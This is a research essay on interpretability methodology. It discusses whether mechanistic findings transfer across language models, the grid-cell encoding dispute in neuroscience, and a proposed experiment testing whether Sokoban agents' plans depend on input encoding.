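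Later results also suggest that the basic mechanism is general. Sequence completion is the standard task for studying induction heads, and its circuits transferred between all the variants tested, even in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But identifying an induction head isn't enough to explain what it does in a particular circuit. In the IOI circuit, such heads help signal that John's name has been repeated, rather than predicting the next word directly.

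Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding from one model to another. Two models could have the "same" component in any of five respects:

- it does the same job
- it appears at a similar point in training
- it occupies a similar layer
- it interacts with other components in the same way
- it corresponds to a similar region of the model's weights or activations

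Induction heads meet the first four. Trott suggests that they generalise well partly because they operate on tokens, the units the model receives, and directly help predict the next one. "Indirect object" is a category from human grammar, and there is no particular reason why a model would process every sentence containing one in the same way.

Trott tested part of this proposal on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Instead of templates, the test used ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the measure was

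average attention to the previous token = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *Aₕ*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *Aₕ*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to the token before it, and the sum starts at the second token. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training. The layer in which it appeared varied much more. Larger models developed it somewhat earlier and more strongly. These models all share one design and one set of training data, so the test doesn't show that the finding would extend to other families. It also measured only where the heads attend, not what later layers do with the information.

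### Directions carry across models

Some findings about language models are directions, which are lists of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activations or use to read a variable from them. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether directions found in one model work in others. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tried up to 110 source-target pairs. One direction makes a model refuse requests, another picks out correct answers to questions, and a third separates positive from negative reviews.

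Models can have different numbers of activations, so a direction can't simply be copied from one to another. The researchers ran the same prompts through both models and fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They used this map to convert the direction, then measured

recovery = (effect of the converted direction − baseline) / (effect of the target's own direction − baseline)

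A map fit on ordinary questions recovered 54 percent of the effect on refusals. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the data used to fit the map raised this to 102 percent, while random directions recovered about 1 percent or less. Model size made little difference, as a refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101 percent of the effect in one with 70 billion.

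The range of prompts mattered much more. A map fit only on school mathematics problems recovered 2 percent of the refusal effect. The format of the prompts could also make a large difference. The map fit on ordinary questions, including 600 from a science test called ARC, recovered only 16 percent of the improvement on that test. The direction for correct answers applies to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map had been fit on questions alone. When the researchers added prompts with both parts, recovery rose to 88 percent.

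So linear directions can transfer between model families and very different model sizes if the map's data include the right kind of input. A matching direction shows that two models represent something in corresponding ways, but they may still compute it by different steps. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer, and note that circuits may need a different kind of map.

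## How can one test whether a result depends on the input encoding?

A well-documented example of a finding that depends on an encoding comes from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons that fire whenever an animal stands at a corner of an imaginary lattice of triangles covering the floor. They help the animal track its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, found units that fired in similar lattices, and concluded that such units arise naturally from the task.

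### Grid cells and the choice of target

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this conclusion by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities as a simulated animal moved around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output the animal's position. The researchers varied the type of network, the training settings and the encoding of the output:

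- Cartesian coordinates
- polar coordinates, a distance and an angle
- Gaussian bumps, where each of many output units has a preferred place and is less active the further the animal is from it
- differences of Gaussians, which subtract a wider bump, so that activity dips in a ring around the preferred place
- differences of softmaxes, a variant that rescales both bumps across all the output units before subtracting

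According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 percent of the networks learned path integration, but only about 10 percent of those showed anything like grid cells. This count was generous, since a network qualified if even one unit scored high enough. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, so the share among path-integrating networks in general is probably lower.

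Lattices appeared reliably only with differences of softmaxes. The ring around each preferred place gives the targets a strong pattern at one spacing, and a network can reproduce that pattern efficiently with waves of the same spacing. Three such waves in directions 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal lattice. The researchers therefore set the spacing of the lattice when they choose the width of the bumps.

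One experiment comes close to a controlled test. Real place cells, the neurons the output units are supposed to imitate, often fire in several places and over areas of different sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets these properties, the networks located the animal just as accurately, but the lattices disappeared.

The original modellers agree that the target matters. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network and found that targets shaped like broad bumps produced square lattices. Bumps with a surrounding dip produced irregular patterns, and adding the dip while also preventing negative activity produced hexagons. They regard both conditions as simple and biologically plausible. Removing the most grid-like units from a trained network made it much worse at tracking position,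 while removing the least grid-like units had little effect. This test showed that the network used its grid cells, but it could not show whether a network with a different target would have had any.

The modellers also replied to the criticism directly. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the modellers said that the theory already covered the new results and that plain Gaussian targets can also work with suitable settings. The critics answer that the code released to support this used a more elaborate network, and that its square lattices vanished when they reduced dropout, the random silencing of units during training.

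The two sides also disagree about how precisely the bump width must be set. Schaeffer and colleagues say changing it from 12 to 11 or 13 centimetres eliminates the grid cells. The reply reported that the grid cells persist across that range in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. The critics then reran their wider sweep, from 8 to 20 centimetres, with 4,096 units and still found the result highly sensitive to the width.

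Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider the fine-tuning argument interesting but not decisive, since a brain could use the right settings. They think the ringed targets are a bigger problem, because these fit real place cells less well than plain Gaussians do. But they think path integration explains part of the pattern. Models that only encode position produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which animals don't show. Adding path integration aligns the lattices.

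This dispute concerns the target that a network learns to produce. Every network received velocities in the same form, so the dispute isn't evidence about handcrafted observations. It does show that two groups of networks can perform a task equally well but differ in the feature researchers want to explain, because their targets had different formats.

### Changing only the encoding

To test whether a result depends on the observation space, researchers would train networks on two encodings of one task, keep everything else fixed and repeat the same analysis on both. Grandien and colleagues call it unfair to compare symbolic agents with deep agents that work from pixels. That objection is sensible when comparing scores, but the purpose of this experiment is to measure the effect of the difference in input.

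Keeping the architecture fixed is hard because the encoder has to fit the input. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024) presents a sliding-tile puzzle that can display its tiles as codes or as pieces of a photograph without changing the rules. But its comparison of the two also replaced a convolutional network with a fully connected one, so it can't isolate the effect of the input encoding. A simple remedy is to enlarge the symbolic board to the same dimensions as the image, so that one encoder can process both.

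Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as finding the mechanism. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the grid-cell work, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is weaker evidence than prediction, because researchers can easily make a network with many parameters reproduce a known result. Similarly, if researchers can change a probe's label, layer and threshold after seeing the results, they are likely to find something in either network.

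The agents being compared need to be equally skilled, because a weak agent may lack a mechanism that it would have developed with more training. Guez and colleagues report that the original Sokoban agent solved 80 percent of levels after 20 million steps and 99 percent after a billion. If one input encoding slows learning, comparing agents after equal training mixes the effects of encoding and skill. Researchers can compare the agents when each first reaches a given score, and again at the end of training.

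Probes on the raw observation show how much of a result the probe could have worked out by itself. This baseline differs between formats, so each format needs its own. One way to compare them is

gap closed = (score on activations − score on raw input) / (100 − score on raw input)

For Bush and colleagues' box-direction scores in Sokoban, this gives (93 − 25)/75 = 0.91 for probes on single squares and (95 − 52)/48 = 0.90 for probes that also receive the neighbouring squares. From the plain differences, 68 and 43 points, one would wrongly conclude that the larger probe found much less in the network.

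Comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture can rule out a different explanation, that random layers alone make a variable readable. Random layers can do this even for complicated variables. For example, object-recognition networks with random weights contain units that resemble the brain's place cells and head-direction cells. When the evidence is a visual pattern, smoothed random noise can serve as a similar control. Sorscher and colleagues found that the "grid cells" in one earlier model scored no higher than such noise.

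Scrambling or rotating the input separates its information from its arrangement. Suppose each square's code is a list *x*, and researchers multiply it by a fixed rotation matrix *Q*. No number then stands for "wall" or "box", but nothing is lost. If the first layer originally had weights *W*, weights of *WQ*ᵀ would undo the change exactly:

(*WQ*ᵀ)(*Qx*) = *Wx*

Every network for the named inputs therefore has an exact equivalent for the rotated ones, so if training produces a different mechanism, the difference must come from how training searches for a solution. A decision tree that tests one variable at a time has no such equivalent, so I expect rotation to damage readable policies far more than neural networks.

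Shuffling the squares of the board in the same way in every level preserves the information but separates neighbours. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring positions, so one trained on shuffled boards may play worse, and differences in the results could then come from skill rather than the encoding. Rotating the whole board by 90 degrees keeps neighbours together and needs no retraining. If a probe decodes a plan, its arrows should rotate with the board. If it has only learned that boxes in one corner usually go left, it will still predict "left" there.

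For language models, the equivalent is to change the tokenisation, for example by giving a model 147 as one token or as three digits. This tests whether a feature represents the number or the token. A clean test requires training a new model for each tokenisation, as Fu and colleagues did for addition. Splitting a number in an existing model's prompt takes much less compute, but the model may have seen few numbers split that way, so it could fail just because the input is unfamiliar.

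### A test design for Sokoban

Sokoban suits this test because researchers have already traced plans in agents that see symbolic boards, but nobody has repeated that work on agents trained on the original sprites. The design below has five versions, which all use the same recurrent network, DRC(3,3), and the same levels. All but the first use the original encoder's filter sizes, 8 and 4 pixels.

| Version | Input | Encoder strides | Internal grid | Squares per grid position |
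|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel per square | 10 × 10 × 3 | 1 and 1 | 10 × 10 | 1 |
| Flat blocks | 80 × 80 × 3, each square a plain 8 × 8 block of colour | 4 and 2 | 10 × 10 | 1 |
| Sprites, aligned | 80 × 80 × 3, 8 × 8 sprites | 4 and 2 | 10 × 10 | 1 |
| Sprites, coarse | The same sprites | 4 and 3 | 7 × 7 | 1.5 |
| Sprites, fine | The same sprites | 3 and 2 | 14 × 14 | 0.75 |

Flat blocks and aligned sprites differ only in the pictures, so comparing them shows the effect of having to recognise objects. Comparing aligned sprites with the two misaligned versions, which use 7 × 7 and 14 × 14 grids, shows the effect of alignment. Both misaligned versions are necessary because the 7 × 7 grid also gives the agent less memory, with 49 positions instead of 100. If the plan becomes unreadable on the 7 × 7 grid but not on the 14 × 14 grid, lack of space may be the cause.

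Each version needs several training runs from different random starting points. In one part of the grid-cell study, only one of 1,086 runs beat the scores typical of the working target, and two other runs with the same settings did badly. If a mechanism forms in only half of all runs, a single run has a 50 percent chance of missing it, while the chance that five runs all miss it is about 3 percent. Five runs of each version would mean training 25 networks.

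The analysis would use the same box and agent directions as the earlier studies. Probes on single grid positions suit only the aligned versions, so every version also needs probes that receive a whole layer, which has 1,568 numbers on the coarse grid, 3,200 on the aligned one and 6,272 on the fine one. Probes this large could do some of the planning themselves, so the untrained and raw-input baselines matter more. The interventions would follow Bush and colleagues' method, including the comparison with random vectors.

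A result might count as a success if probes close at least 80 percent of the gap and interventions redirect the agent at least 30 percentage points more often than random vectors do. Choosing the thresholds before training matters more than their exact values.

The results could follow several patterns:

| Result at equal skill | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Single-position probes work in all aligned versions, and whole-layer probes and interventions work everywhere | The strong hypothesis is false for these inputs. Alignment makes the plan easier to read, as the weak hypothesis predicts |
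| The plan is readable with flat blocks but not with aligned sprites | Recognising objects changes or hides the plan. This favours the strong hypothesis if the methods could have found a hidden plan |
| The plan is readable in all aligned versions but in neither misaligned one | The finding depends on alignment rather than on symbols |
| Probes work everywhere, but interventions work only with symbolic boards | The sprite agents contain the information, but may not use it in the same way |
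| Runs of one version differ as much as the versions do | The experiment can't attribute any difference to the encoding |

As with the angle in CartPole, failing to find a plan is weak evidence that none exists until the probes have passed a test. Researchers could take a network whose plan they can already read, resample its internal grid so that each position covers 1.5 squares, and run the whole-layer probes on the result. If the probes miss this known plan, their failure on the coarse version is little reason to think that a plan is absent there.

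The misaligned agents might also never become as skilled as the others, or might not benefit from extra time to wait. In either case, as with HalfCheetah's gait, the encoding would have changed the behaviour that the mechanism was meant to explain.

### Environments that offer both inputs

Some existing environments already provide pairs of inputs that researchers can use. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrites Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, to run up to 250 times faster, and adds a harder game with nine floors. Both games offer images and symbolic observations. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) offers both formats for teams of agents. In its cooperative game, agents can recognise a teammate's role in either format, from a code in the symbolic version or a shirt colour in the image.

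| Environment | Image input | Symbolic input |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 63 × 63 × 3 (11,907 numbers) | 1,345 numbers |
| Craftax | 110 × 130 × 3 (42,900) | 8,268 numbers |
| Craftax-MA (teams) | 110 × 130 × 3 (42,900) | 8,465 numbers |
| Craftax-Coop (teams with roles) | 110 × 150 × 3 (49,500) | 8,728 numbers |
| Sliding Puzzles Gym | 84 × 84 pixels | One-hot codes for the tiles |

*PUZZLES* (2024) offers the internal state of many logic puzzles as an alternative to images, but the state has a different shape for each puzzle, so the network has to change too. OCAtari supplies object lists alongside the screen for Atari games. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares three formats of Craftax for language-model agents: images, written descriptions and a map made of text symbols.

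Most research with these environments uses the symbolic format, which takes less compute. Symbolic Craftax runs about ten times faster than the image version, and Matthews and colleagues restricted their benchmark to it. They argue that pixels simply add "an extra layer of representation learning". This assumption is close to the weak hypothesis and is reasonable for a benchmark of exploration and memory, but an interpretability study would have to test it. Their standard agents flatten the symbolic input and use fully connected layers, which performed better than convolutions. An image agent with a convolutional network could therefore have a more readable internal map than the symbolic agent. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), which also has both formats, used the symbolic one for most experiments because it needs a smaller network and less training.

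In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) also trained an agent on symbolic observations, in Craftax-Classic, and examined its value function, which estimates future reward. They edited one thing in a state at a time and compared the estimates. A player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and in 95.61 percent of the tested states the estimate was higher with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe present than with only one or neither. With four cases to choose from, chance is 25 percent. The estimate was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.31 percent of cases, where chance is 50 percent.

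Naderi and colleagues expect no problems in translating between symbols and pixels, because the game builds its images from a fixed set of textures. They didn't train an agent on images to check this. The check would be fairly easy, because their method needs only the network's output. Researchers could edit the same game states, draw each one as an image, and compare the original agent's estimates with those of an equally skilled agent trained on images. This would show whether both agents had learned the rule about diamonds, but not whether they compute it in the same way.

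*Sliding Puzzles Gym* comes closer to probing networks under different visual conditions. de Oliveira and colleagues kept the puzzle the same but increased the number of photographs that could appear on the tiles. Agents needed more training as this number grew, and the accuracy of linear probes on their encoders correlated strongly with their performance. Agents that had mastered their training images also failed on new ones. The probes measured encoder quality but did not test an explanation of how the agent solves the puzzle. None of the studies described here trained matched agents on two encodings of the same task and then compared their mechanisms.

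### What a paper should disclose about its inputs

Most of the information needed to judge whether a result depends on its inputs would fit in a short appendix:

- **The exact observation.** This includes its shape, the meaning and range of each channel, and one worked example. Bush and colleagues and Naderi and colleagues both illustrate their work with game images that their agents never received. Both papers explain this, but a reader who looks only at the figures could easily misunderstand.
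- **Who chose the variables, and what they left out.** An omission can be as important as an inclusion, like the missing river in the masked version of Riverraid.
- **The encoder's filter sizes and strides.** Readers need these to work out whether internal positions match squares of the task, and any offset between them.
- **The training target, as the code computes it.** Several grid-cell papers described differences of Gaussians, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used differences of softmaxes. When they trained networks on the target that the papers described, no grids appeared.
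- **The range of situations.** Training levels, starting positions and prompt templates belong here, listed separately for training and for analysis.
- **What the researchers tried.** They should report how many formats, labels and random starting points they used, including those that failed.
- **Baselines for the same analysis.** Results on the raw observation and on an untrained network belong next to the main result.
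- **Which other formats anyone has tested.** If there are none, the paper's abstract should name the input format along with the finding.
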